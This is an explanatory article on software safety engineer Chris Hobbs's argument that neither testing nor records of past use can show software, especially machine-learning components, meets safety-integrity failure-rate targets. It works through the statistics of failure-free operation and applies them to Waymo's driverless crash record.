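# Chris Hobbs on why testing and field data cannot prove machine-learning components safe

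## Who Chris Hobbs is and what safety standards ask of software

Chris Hobbs is a software safety engineer who spent about fifteen years at QNX, the Canadian company that makes an operating system used in cars, trains and medical devices. He argues that neither testing nor a record of trouble-free use can show that software fails as rarely as safety standards require, and that machine learning makes the problem worse. He makes parts of this argument in white papers, magazine articles, a textbook, talks and an interview.

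Hobbs trained in pure mathematics and mathematical philosophy in London and came to safety work by accident. In the late 1980s he was managing the development of some telecommunications equipment when a programmer, reading the code, noticed that the product could skip a high-voltage check meant to protect technicians. This would happen only under very unusual conditions, high voltages were rare anyway, and management wanted to ship. Hobbs and his boss both refused to sign the release, and the delay cost a great deal. The dispute was over whether the failure was rare enough to accept, and Hobbs recalls in an earlier edition (2017) of his textbook that he had no method at the time for judging the risk.

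At QNX, Hobbs worked in the group that develops the kernel, the core of the operating system, and looked after its safety certification, as he told Elecia White in *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, a 2022 episode of the podcast Embedded. He left the company's staff in February 2024 and has since been a consultant and a visiting researcher at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. His main work is the textbook *Embedded Software Development for Safety-Critical Systems*, now in its third edition (2026). He also edits guidance on complex systems for the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body. The second version, *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)* (2026), starts from the premise that traditional tools cannot adequately analyse the complex systems now in use. According to his biography for ETAPS (2025), a European software conference,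 he is also a stakeholder in the technical committee for UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles.

Readers should weigh Hobbs's arguments knowing that QNX sells certified software. *Building Functional Safety into Complex Software Systems, Part I* (2011), which he wrote as a company white paper, includes a notice for QNX's certified kernel and lists the benefits of buying certified components. A customer who learns that testing cannot prove software safe is more likely to buy them. But some of Hobbs's views work against QNX's commercial interest. *Ten truths about building safe embedded software systems* (2013), which he wrote with the QNX product manager Yi Zheng, names tens of millions of hours of past use as a possible advantage of off-the-shelf software. His doubts about how far such records apply to new uses weaken that selling point.

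### Safety-critical systems and failure rates

Hobbs considers anything that could harm a person or the environment safety-critical, which includes more than reactors and aircraft. A modern soft-drinks machine mixes drinks to order, and because caffeine is poisonous in large doses, the mixing software can poison somebody. A robot vacuum cleaner that fails to stop at the top of the stairs can fall on a child. Devices on the seabed under North Sea oil rigs cut the pipe and seal the well if pressure climbs too high, and their software may have to work for thirty or forty years without attention.

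No useful system is perfectly safe. A train, for example, would be perfectly safe only if it never moved. In an October 2015 lecture at Carleton University, which TIM Review reported, Hobbs said the question is whether a system is "safe enough", and he described three ways of deciding. Under the British-style rule of "as low as reasonably practicable", society sets a level of risk it will not accept and a level it does not mind, and decisions about risks between the two depend on cost. A French rule requires a new system to carry no more overall risk than the equivalent system already in service. A third rule allows a new system to add only a small amount to the background chance of dying in an accident.

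Standards express judgements of this sort as failure rates, meaning the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. A controller that halts a train for no reason has failed, but usually not dangerously. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems and the basis for several industry standards, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions in continuous use, each level has its own range of tolerable failure rates.

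| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Ten million hours is about 1,140 years. Nobody expects one device to run that long, but the figure makes sense for a fleet. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day with a function that just meets the SIL 3 limit of one dangerous failure in ten million hours, that function will fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet about every ten days. The public can therefore reasonably ask for SIL 3, but it is an enormous demand on an engineer with a few prototypes and a delivery date.

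Functions that act only rarely, such as the seabed cut-off, are rated on a separate scale, which measures the probability of failure each time they are needed. On that scale, SIL 3 means between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 1,000. In a worked example in *Building Functional Safety into Complex Software Systems, Part II* (2011), Hobbs uses the strict end of this range, 9,999 correct responses out of 10,000. The two scales are easy to confuse, and a number of test runs on this one does not convert into hours on the other.

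### Systematic faults and random failures

Software is usually rated SIL 3 without a measurement showing that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, because IEC 61508 treats two kinds of failure differently.

Random failures happen to hardware. Components age and wear, identical parts fail at different times, and an engineer can run a large batch, count the failures and calculate a rate. Systematic failures come from a mistake in the specification, design or code. Every copy of the product contains the same mistake and fails whenever the right conditions arise, so replacing the unit does not help. The standard classifies software faults as systematic.

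The standard requires calculated failure rates for hardware, but for software it mainly prescribes development methods, in tables that grade each technique by SIL as recommended, highly recommended or not recommended. A team that skips a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission and show that its substitute is better. Software "developed to SIL 3" is thus software whose developers followed the practices listed for SIL 3. The standard also contains a formula that links hours of failure-free operation to confidence in a failure rate, as Hobbs notes in *Testing Maps The Road To Confidence-From-Use* (2014), an article for the magazine Electronic Design. A claim based on past use can rely on that formula, but most software reaches its SIL through the tables.

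In the Embedded interview, Hobbs gave an example of how loosely the tables can connect with safety. QNX considered one prescribed technique useless and argued this at each certification for some years, but eventually hired students to carry it out so that it could tick the box. Hobbs was nearly as dismissive of Markov models, which describe a system by the probabilities of moving between its states. He said they were in his book because the standards require them and might be gone from the third edition, but they still have a chapter.

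There is still a reasonable case for prescribing methods. Zheng and Hobbs call good processes a measurable stand-in for something largely unmeasurable, because an auditor can check whether a team reviewed its code far more easily than whether the code is good. They add that a sound process gives test results a context in which they mean something. It does not provide a failure rate, however. Like Hobbs, the standards do not treat testing as sufficient. He points out that ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, lists heavy dependence on testing at the end of development as a sign of poor safety culture, and the railway standard EN 50128 states that nobody knows how to prove reasonably complex safety software free of faults.

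Hobbs told White that many standards assume software does not fail randomly, "which of course it does". *The Limits of Testing in Safe Systems* (2011), another of his Electronic Design articles, gives an example in which two threads, strands of a program that run at the same time, each repeatedly add to a shared number. Anyone reading the code would expect the final value to lie between 10 and 20, and it did every time Hobbs ran the program, 10,000 times in all. Teachers set the same program as a class exercise for years before a student spotted that the result can be as low as 2. A mathematical check of the program's possible states finds a sequence of 90 steps that produces a 2.

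The fault in that program is systematic, since it is in the code from the first day. Whether it causes a failure depends on the exact order in which the processor switches between the threads, which varies from run to run and which users can't see. To them, the program seems to fail rarely and at random. So the standard is right that the cause is systematic, and Hobbs is right that the failures look random. A failure rate measures how often they occur, whatever their cause. Some engineers still reject the idea of a software failure rate because nothing in a program corrodes or wears out. Hobbs's argument depends on the idea, because he argues that testing falls short of establishing that rate.

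### Machine-learning components and safety cases

A machine-learning component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, that learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. In a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, no line of code describes a pedestrian. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's answers match a set of labelled examples. Many of the techniques in the IEC 61508 tables, such as coding rules and source code inspection, suit the ordinary program around the network but are of little use for checking the weights. Hobbs discusses the 2010 edition, published before neural networks became the usual way to recognise objects in images.

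The distinction between cause and appearance still applies to networks. A typical network with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same image every time, so its errors are systematic. But no two images of the road are quite the same, so over many hours of driving those errors too will look like random failures with some average rate.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. As Zheng and Hobbs describe it, the central claim specifies what the system will do, how dependably, under what conditions, and how likely it is to reach a safe state if it cannot. Test results and service records are evidence for this claim. Ten thousand hours without a failure may amply support one level of dependability but give almost no support for a higher one, and those hours count only to the extent that their conditions match those in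 the claim.

### The argument in outline

Hobbs's argument begins with how strict the safety target is. In the 2022 interview, he uses the SIL 3 limit as an example and says that assessing software against it is not easy. The 2014 article expresses the same limit as a sample claim of 1,141 years of failure-free operation.

The second step in Hobbs's argument is that testing samples too few of a program's possible states. Both white papers and the 2011 magazine article are mainly about this. An elevator controller simple enough to draw on one page can contain a fault that traps passengers, and testers will find it only if they think to look for it. A program with many threads has too many possible states to count. According to the 2014 Electronic Design article, a small modern operating system with about 800 machine-level instructions in its core has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible internal states,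 while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ protons. But a count of states does not give a failure rate, because a program may behave correctly in nearly all of them. The statistical argument is stronger, and here Hobbs agrees with Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who showed in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing can establish that software meets the most extreme reliability targets. Both white papers list a 2001 survey by Littlewood, Peter Popov and Strigini in their references, but that survey is about design diversity, the use of differently built versions of the same software.

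The third step in Hobbs's argument is that hours of past use transfer badly to a changed system, even though a successful product gathers far more hours with customers than in any laboratory. In Part I he says that software "wears out" when its surroundings change, even if nobody touches the code. In the 2014 article he says that a figure from past use is valid only if all the hours came from identical systems. For the same reason he prefers the phrase "confidence from use" to the standards' "proven in use". He and Zheng call records of past use essential for building claims about dependability, but he objects to carrying the number over to a changed system without a justification.

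The fourth step is that trained networks make both problems worse. This step matters most for driverless cars, but Hobbs has said the least about it. The source is about four minutes of the Embedded interview, in which a listener asked how to ensure the safety of a system that nobody can fully audit, such as one driven by machine learning. Hobbs replied that the question was to some extent impossible to answer, because people rely on such systems without knowing how they work. He calls this "intellectual debt", a term he borrows from Jonathan Zittrain. He then called modern software testing "digital homeopathy", a phrase he had used in 2014 about ordinary programs. His abstract for the 2025 ETAPS keynote mentions intellectual debt again but not machine learning, and is mainly about systems that become dangerous although no component has failed. The 2026 edition of the book has a chapter on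 software failure rates but none with machine learning in its title.

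## What failure-free testing and past use can show

A long run of testing without a failure is evidence of a low failure rate, and a short calculation gives its strength. If a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is exp(−rT), which shrinks as the run gets longer. When a run ends with no failure, either the testers were lucky or the rate is below r, and a longer run makes luck less plausible. Statisticians turn this into a level of confidence:

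Confidence that the rate is below r = 1 − exp(−rT)

For 95% confidence, exp(−rT) must equal 0.05, so rT is about 3. An engineer therefore needs about 3/r failure-free hours, or 4.6/r for 99% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means only that a system with failure rate r would have a one-in-twenty chance of running for 3/r hours without failing.

| Level | Upper limit per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time with one device | Time with 1,000 devices running nonstop |
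|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same numbers of hours. IEC 61508 has its own table, reprinted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). That table requires 300 million hours at SIL 3 because it is based on the strictest failure rate in the SIL 3 range, 10⁻⁸ per hour.

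A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would accumulate 30 million hours in a month, but only after the function is released. Before that, a company has just its test rigs. For functions that act on demand, the same calculation uses tests instead of hours. In Part II of his white paper, Hobbs calculates that it takes about 53,000 tests without a failure to be 99.5% confident of at most one failure per 10,000 demands. If one test fails, the developers must correct the system and restart the count.

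The formula rests on four assumptions: the failure rate stays constant, the system does not change, the tests follow the operational profile (the mix of situations the system will meet in real use), and somebody notices every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood interpret these assumptions very strictly, requiring the future mix of inputs to be identical to the past mix, because a single new input can switch the software into a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its job. Hidden dependencies can also make past use unreliable as evidence. In one assessment they describe, the developers were sure that their software did not use GPS, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

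These conditions are hard to meet for an operating system. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a customer with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, over three times what is needed for SIL 3. One run lasts from start-up to shut-down, and its input is everything the system receives in that time, including the order and timing. That sequence will almost never occur twice, so Ladkin and Littlewood see no practical way to show that future use will match the logs. The conditions are easier to meet for some nuclear protection systems, which return to the same starting state after each demand.

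### Why other evidence does not close the gap

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian version of the calculation, in which the engineer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as failure-free hours accumulate. If the engineer starts by considering every rate equally likely, then after t₀ failure-free hours the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and one chance in ten of running for another 9,000. The same starting belief gives the formula 1 − exp(−rT), so the choice between Bayesian and frequentist statistics makes no difference here.

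Civil aviation's target is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. An engineer with no prior knowledge of a system's reliability must observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running another billion without failure.

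Littlewood and Strigini admit that treating all failure rates as equally likely is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a system was built. They therefore ask what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineer must already believe the chance is 46%. The testing adds only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief.

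A good development method could in principle justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects and the engineer began with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves one chance in twelve of missing the target. Success here means the earlier product achieved the extreme reliability, which few developers could show even once.

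Debugging brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. After the 40th failure in tests of a command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After the 130th failure, the ratio was about 70. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

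Some developers have separate teams write the same program and take a vote among the versions' outputs. This would help more if the versions failed independently, but an input that one team's version gets wrong is often hard for the others too. Mathematical proofs may contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining all this evidence supports more confidence than any one part does, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the improvement is not dramatic.

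Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that classical statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing for life-critical software, and that models of reliability growth during debugging do not remove the need for it.

Neither result rules out extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. They argue that nobody could have justified confidence in that level of reliability in advance.

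### Hobbs's 2 + 2 program

In a 2014 Electronic Design article, Hobbs illustrates the problem of untestable states with a program that adds 2 and 2 and prints the answer. Printing depends on the operating system, which has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible states, and a complete test would have to run the program in every one. Hobbs ran it 1,000 times on his laptop and got 4 each time. He says this means nothing for test coverage, since he could not tell whether a timer had ever interrupted the program at an awkward moment. He also had not tested what happens if another program crashes while it has the output channel locked.

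Hobbs is right about coverage, but by the formula, the 1,000 runs give 95% confidence that the program fails in fewer than about three runs in 1,000 under the conditions on that laptop. A representative sample does not need to cover the states, because situations that occur often in use will also occur often in the sample. But testing cannot establish SIL 3, because rare failures take too long to appear.

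Hobbs relies on the statistical argument himself in the same article, but one of his figures is wrong. He quotes a typical industry claim that 1,141 years of failure-free operation gives 95% confidence in a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and he does not question the arithmetic. But 1,141 years is only 10 million hours, so rT is 1 and the confidence is about 63%. Reaching 95% would take three times as long. In his other example he understates the confidence, saying that 5 million failure-free hours give 95% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour when they give over 99%. Correcting the first figure strengthens his case, because the real requirement is even harder to meet.

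Hobbs uses the term "digital homeopathy" for setting up random conditions that exercise a tiny fraction of a system's states. He would rather testers used their knowledge to choose conditions likely to cause trouble. For the 2 + 2 program, he suggests running many copies at once so that they compete for the output channel.

Deliberately awkward tests are a good way to find faults. If they all pass, an engineer has good reason to feel more confident but cannot calculate a failure rate, because the formula needs tests that follow the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini likewise regard stress testing of software mainly as an aid to debugging. The reliability specialist Bishop (2013) offers a partial solution in an email discussion, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*. He reports that, under certain assumptions, a change of profile can raise the failure rate massively, but that testing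 all parts of the code evenly makes the estimate much less sensitive to such changes.

Testing is very effective against frequent faults. Hobbs gives the example of a temperature sensor that fails about every two weeks. If the company had run ten of them for a month under field conditions, he puts the chance of noticing the problem at 99.999999794%. The formula gives the same figure, 1 − exp(−20), because about 20 failures would be expected in that time. The same test would have about one chance in 1,500 of revealing a fault that occurs at the SIL 3 limit.

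### Records of past use

A "proven in use" claim applies the same arithmetic to past hours of customer use. Like Hobbs, other engineers dislike the standards' term. In the 2013 email discussion, Steve Tockey called it "patently absurd", and Graydon described the claim as an argument by analogy that software which worked in one situation will work in a similar one.

Hobbs shows how a small change can break the analogy. Suppose the 2 + 2 program has worked well for years and a customer asks for 2 + 3. The programmer changes one digit, and the program prints 5. Another customer then asks for 2 + 127, and the program prints −127. It stores its answer in a type of variable that cannot hold a number above 127 on the programmer's machine, so 129 wraps round to a negative value. The two edits look equally harmless, and no amount of past use adding 2 and 2 could have shown which one would fail.

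Hobbs uses the European rocket Ariane 5 as an example of software that "wears out" in new surroundings. The rocket reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 whose software had a good flight record. As Hobbs recounts in Part I, Ariane 5 accelerated harder than Ariane 4, and in 1996 it broke up 37 seconds after launch, at a cost of about $370 million.

The temperature sensor comes from a hypothetical case in Ladkin (2013), *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*. Hobbs says the processor was replaced, but in Ladkin's version the main processor and its software stay the same and only the supporting chips change. A supplier has 100 sensors in the field, which have run for a combined total of over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. By the formula, this gives more than 99% confidence in SIL 1. The supplier then fits new supporting chips, with thorough evidence that they execute the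 old instructions identically, and sells the sensor to a plant that runs very hot for several hours a day. Earlier customers' plants had reached such temperatures only occasionally and had then shut down, which restarted the software.

In the heat, the new chips raise error signals more often than the old ones. Sometimes four arrive at once, the space for logging them overflows, and the sensor stops. It now fails every two weeks, about 300 times the rate SIL 1 allows. According to Ladkin, the original record would have met the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, because that edition required only "sufficiently similar" use.

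In Ladkin's story, the supplier then repairs the software, analyses it thoroughly and accumulates another half a million failure-free hours. A new customer wants SIL 2, which needs 3 million, so the supplier declines. The customer buys from a competitor that keeps poorer records but has followed the prescribed development methods, and the assessor approves the purchase. A company that takes the statistics seriously can therefore lose business to one that ignores them.

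Real records also miss failures. When Hobbs joined QNX, the company had kept careful records of hours of use and reported failures, but he explained on Embedded that nobody knew what share of failures customers reported. A driver whose car radio freezes turns it off and on again, and QNX never hears about it. If customers report one failure in a hundred, a record with no reported failures needs 100 times as many hours to support the same claim, or 3 billion hours for SIL 3. Hobbs was also unsure whether to count a fault that stopped the radio in every car in the world as one failure or a million.

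His answer was a Bayesian fault tree. An ordinary fault tree starts from a failure of the whole system and traces the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. The Bayesian kind attaches probabilities to these links, so an engineer can reason from a failure back to its likely causes or from a fault forward to its effects. Hobbs identified three ways an operating system can fail: it misses an event, handles the event wrongly, or handles it correctly but corrupts its own internal state. He then searched the failure logs to find how often each occurred and whether new releases changed that rate. In *Fault Tree Analysis with Bayesian Belief Networks for Safety-Critical Software*, Hobbs (2010) values the technique for combining "hard and soft evidence", in practice measurements and expert judgement, in one calculation. It makes the judgements visible, so others can challenge them. But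 by Littlewood and Strigini's result, a strong conclusion drawn from modest data still depends mostly on those judgements.

Hobbs thinks past-use data is worth keeping. He notes that most software problems seem to depend on a few conditions occurring together. A system with 30 on-off settings has about a billion combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any three settings. If behaviour depends on interactions among so few conditions, he argues, engineers can apply figures from one version to the next with "appropriate care". He admits that no theory defines appropriate care, and he calls for a justified way of combining figures from different systems. Until such a method exists, the transfer depends on engineers recognising dangerous values such as 127.

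### Whether software fails at random

All these calculations treat software failures as random events. Hobbs defends this in a chapter of his textbook that he says many safety engineers consider heretical. The blog *Software Heresy* quotes him as calling the assumption that all software failures are systematic "extremely naive". He says that assumption dates from when single-threaded programs ran on simple processors, and that it wrongly supposes the hardware always executes a correct program correctly. He told *Embedded* that modern chips come with twenty or more pages of known defects. According to the blog, he also argues that if software failures are systematic because they have definite causes, then hardware failures are systematic too.

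Daniels and Tudor reject hardware-style statistics for most software. They point out that the usual model gives every run the same probability of success, but real programs keep state between runs. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. Another program, started on 1 March 2016, mishandles leap days. By the end of 28 February 2020, it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and it fails the next day.

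Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the model's own conditions. That is correct, and a single copy of the leap-year program hardly counts against the formula, because its record supports only a claim of less than one failure in about 11,700 hours, and the program does fail less often than that. But a thousand copies would accumulate 35 million failure-free hours in the same four years, enough for over 95% confidence in SIL 3, and then all fail on one day. The formula treats every hour as separate evidence, but copies that share a calendar reach the same dates together, so their hours are not independent. An engineer who does not know about the fault cannot see this from the record.

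The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Daniels and Tudor accept the statistics for a simple safety interlock with no memory, which is much like the nuclear protection systems that Ladkin and Littlewood favour. Ladkin wrote in the 2013 discussion that the method's assumptions make it mostly impractical for real software. The two sides disagree more about what to do instead. Daniels and Tudor recommend mathematical proof and the aviation standard DO-178C, which assigns no failure rates to software. They report that in nearly thirty years no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. This record is good evidence for the standard, but it is still an argument from past use, and it leaves out accidents in which the requirements were unsafe, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

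The argument came up again in February 2025 on the System Safety mailing list, in a thread about a talk by the software engineer Paul Sherwood. Sherwood wrote that his team had established that software on new multicore systems behaves randomly, and that they could model its failure rates statistically. In *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, Ladkin (2025) replied that Littlewood and Strigini had shown in 1993 that such methods cannot establish SIL 2 to SIL 4 in advance. He was astonished that people still did not know this. Jones (2025), a software researcher, called the 1993 paper a position paper with "back of the envelope calculations"; Ladkin replied that the calculations are precise. Jones also thought that reaching these levels is "not impossible" but probably costs more than most people will pay.

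Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but his summary goes further than the 1993 paper, which sets no boundary at SIL 2. If the formula's conditions hold, a company with 1,000 units on test could support a SIL 2 claim in four months, so Jones is right that cost is the obstacle at that level. SIL 3 would take the same company more than three years, during which it could not change the software. The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours would take over 340 years.

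## What miles driven show about autonomous vehicles

The formula for failure-free operation works for miles as well as hours. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous car's death rate is no higher, its developer would have to drive it about 275 million miles without a death, which is roughly 3 divided by the 2013 rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

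Testing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers would take far longer, because some people would still die in them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, cite RAND's estimate that if cars really are 20% safer, proving that they are safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, during which some 43 people would die. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same test fleet.

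Hobbs discusses autonomous cars in the Embedded interview but does not calculate mileage. RAND calculated its figures by applying the statistical argument he shares with Littlewood and Strigini.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on the System Safety mailing list, called the 400-year figure "just silly". He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini, quoted by Chambers (2025) in the same thread, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before it begins. He compared this with certifying airliners. Regulators can see afterwards that most types have had few accidents, but at certification they have to judge whether a new type will be one of the rare bad ones. Strigini is right about what the study asks, since Jones's fleet can exist only after somebody has let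 100,000 unproven cars onto the road. But one company has now driven almost as far as RAND's first figure.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports on its *Safety Impact* page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026. They drove those miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance.

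| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment | about 80 | about 440 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | about 7 | about 93 | 93% |
| A serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that federal rules require it to file. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. These figures exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The human injury-crash rate varies greatly by location, with 1.95 crashes per million miles in the Phoenix figures and 6.71 in San Francisco's.

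Waymo also raises the human injury figure because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Austin was the only city where Waymo did worse than people, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).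 Waymo's own, more recent figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but that is a different measure. Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

Chance cannot explain differences this large. With about 180 injury crashes, chance might shift Waymo's rate by about 15% either way. Three serious crashes are a much smaller sample, but the expected number over that distance is still unlikely to be above nine, far below 58.

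Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. News reports describe at least two fatal crashes in the period. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that in January 2025 a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it pulled into a parking lot, landed in front of another car, and died. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) includes that death in a review of the company's crashes.

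Two deaths in 271 million miles is a lower rate than the national 1.09 per 100 million, but the sample is so small that, at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 2.3. Neither crash description suggests that the Waymo did anything wrong, and excluding both deaths lowers the upper limit to 1.1, almost exactly the national rate. Excluding them would be too generous to Waymo, since the national rate includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers was blameless. However, the national rate also counts a death in a two-car crash once against the miles of both cars, which makes it a harsh standard for a single fleet.

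Counting both deaths, Waymo would need about 580 million miles without a third death to show with 95% confidence that it matches the national figure. A third death came in August 2026, when a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

### Whether injuries can stand in for deaths

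Critics of RAND's model say it is a mistake to wait for deaths, because a car that is much better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, and ordinary crashes are frequent enough to measure. Waymo's results support this, since its advantage is larger for serious crashes than for injury crashes in general. Its cars also avoid speeding, drunk driving and distracted driving, which are leading causes of road deaths. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

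I would expect the inference to hold for the kinds of crash that people have.

Miles driven are weaker evidence about failures that only machines have. In April 2026 the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down across Wuhan, and its cars stopped where they were, some on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. Like the leap-day bug, a fault of this kind affects a whole fleet at once, so a long record from many separate cars gives little warning of it.

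Averages can also hide large differences between types of crash. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are down 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%. Philip Koopman, the engineer behind the UL 4600 standard, and the law professor William Widen object to judging safety by the average alone, because it can hide unacceptable risks. A fleet could halve total deaths and still endanger one group of road users more than human drivers do. Waymo's figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all down by more than 80%, which is good evidence against that worry, at least for injuries.

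### Human drivers and SIL 3

Being as safe as a human driver is a different target from SIL 3. At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, Waymo's 271 million miles come to about 9 million hours. Even if nothing had gone wrong, the formula would give 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than three times the SIL 3 limit. Demonstrating SIL 3 with the same confidence would take 30 million hours without a failure, or 900 million miles at that speed. Assuming an average of 15 miles per hour would raise Waymo's total to only 18 million hours.

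At 30 miles per hour, the human death rate is also about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls in the SIL 2 range. An autonomous car could therefore match the human death rate and still have three times the maximum rate allowed for SIL 3.

The two targets also cover different things. A SIL limits the dangerous failures of one function, such as emergency braking, whether or not anyone gets hurt, while crash statistics count harm regardless of who caused it. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo, and in 24 more someone else ran into it another way.

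The Waymo may have contributed in perhaps five of the 78. In one of these, the Waymo had strayed onto a freeway it was not equipped for and stopped in the right lane. A driver who swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's cars probably drove over 100 million miles in those months, so five dangerous failures would mean a rate of roughly 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, in the SIL 1 range. That rate leaves out failures that hurt nobody, such as the Waymo that blocked a highway on-ramp in Miami for 45 minutes while other drivers swerved past.

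### Updates, new cities and rare situations

All these figures pool miles from many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo says splitting them up would leave too little data for each version. Chambers, a systems engineer, takes the strictest view, that changing a line of code or a parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on earlier hours. Strigini agrees with Koopman that it is normally wrong to assume the system doesn't change. He still finds the calculation useful, because a safety claim that fails even under ideal conditions is plainly too optimistic.

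Waymo could judge each software version separately on injury crashes, but it has to pool versions to judge deaths. If one version drove 50 million miles, it would have about 34 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, while human drivers would have about 190, so a version that had become as bad as human drivers would stand out. Over the same distance at the national rate, there would be only about half a death. A fault in the newest version might not show up in the pooled death total for years.

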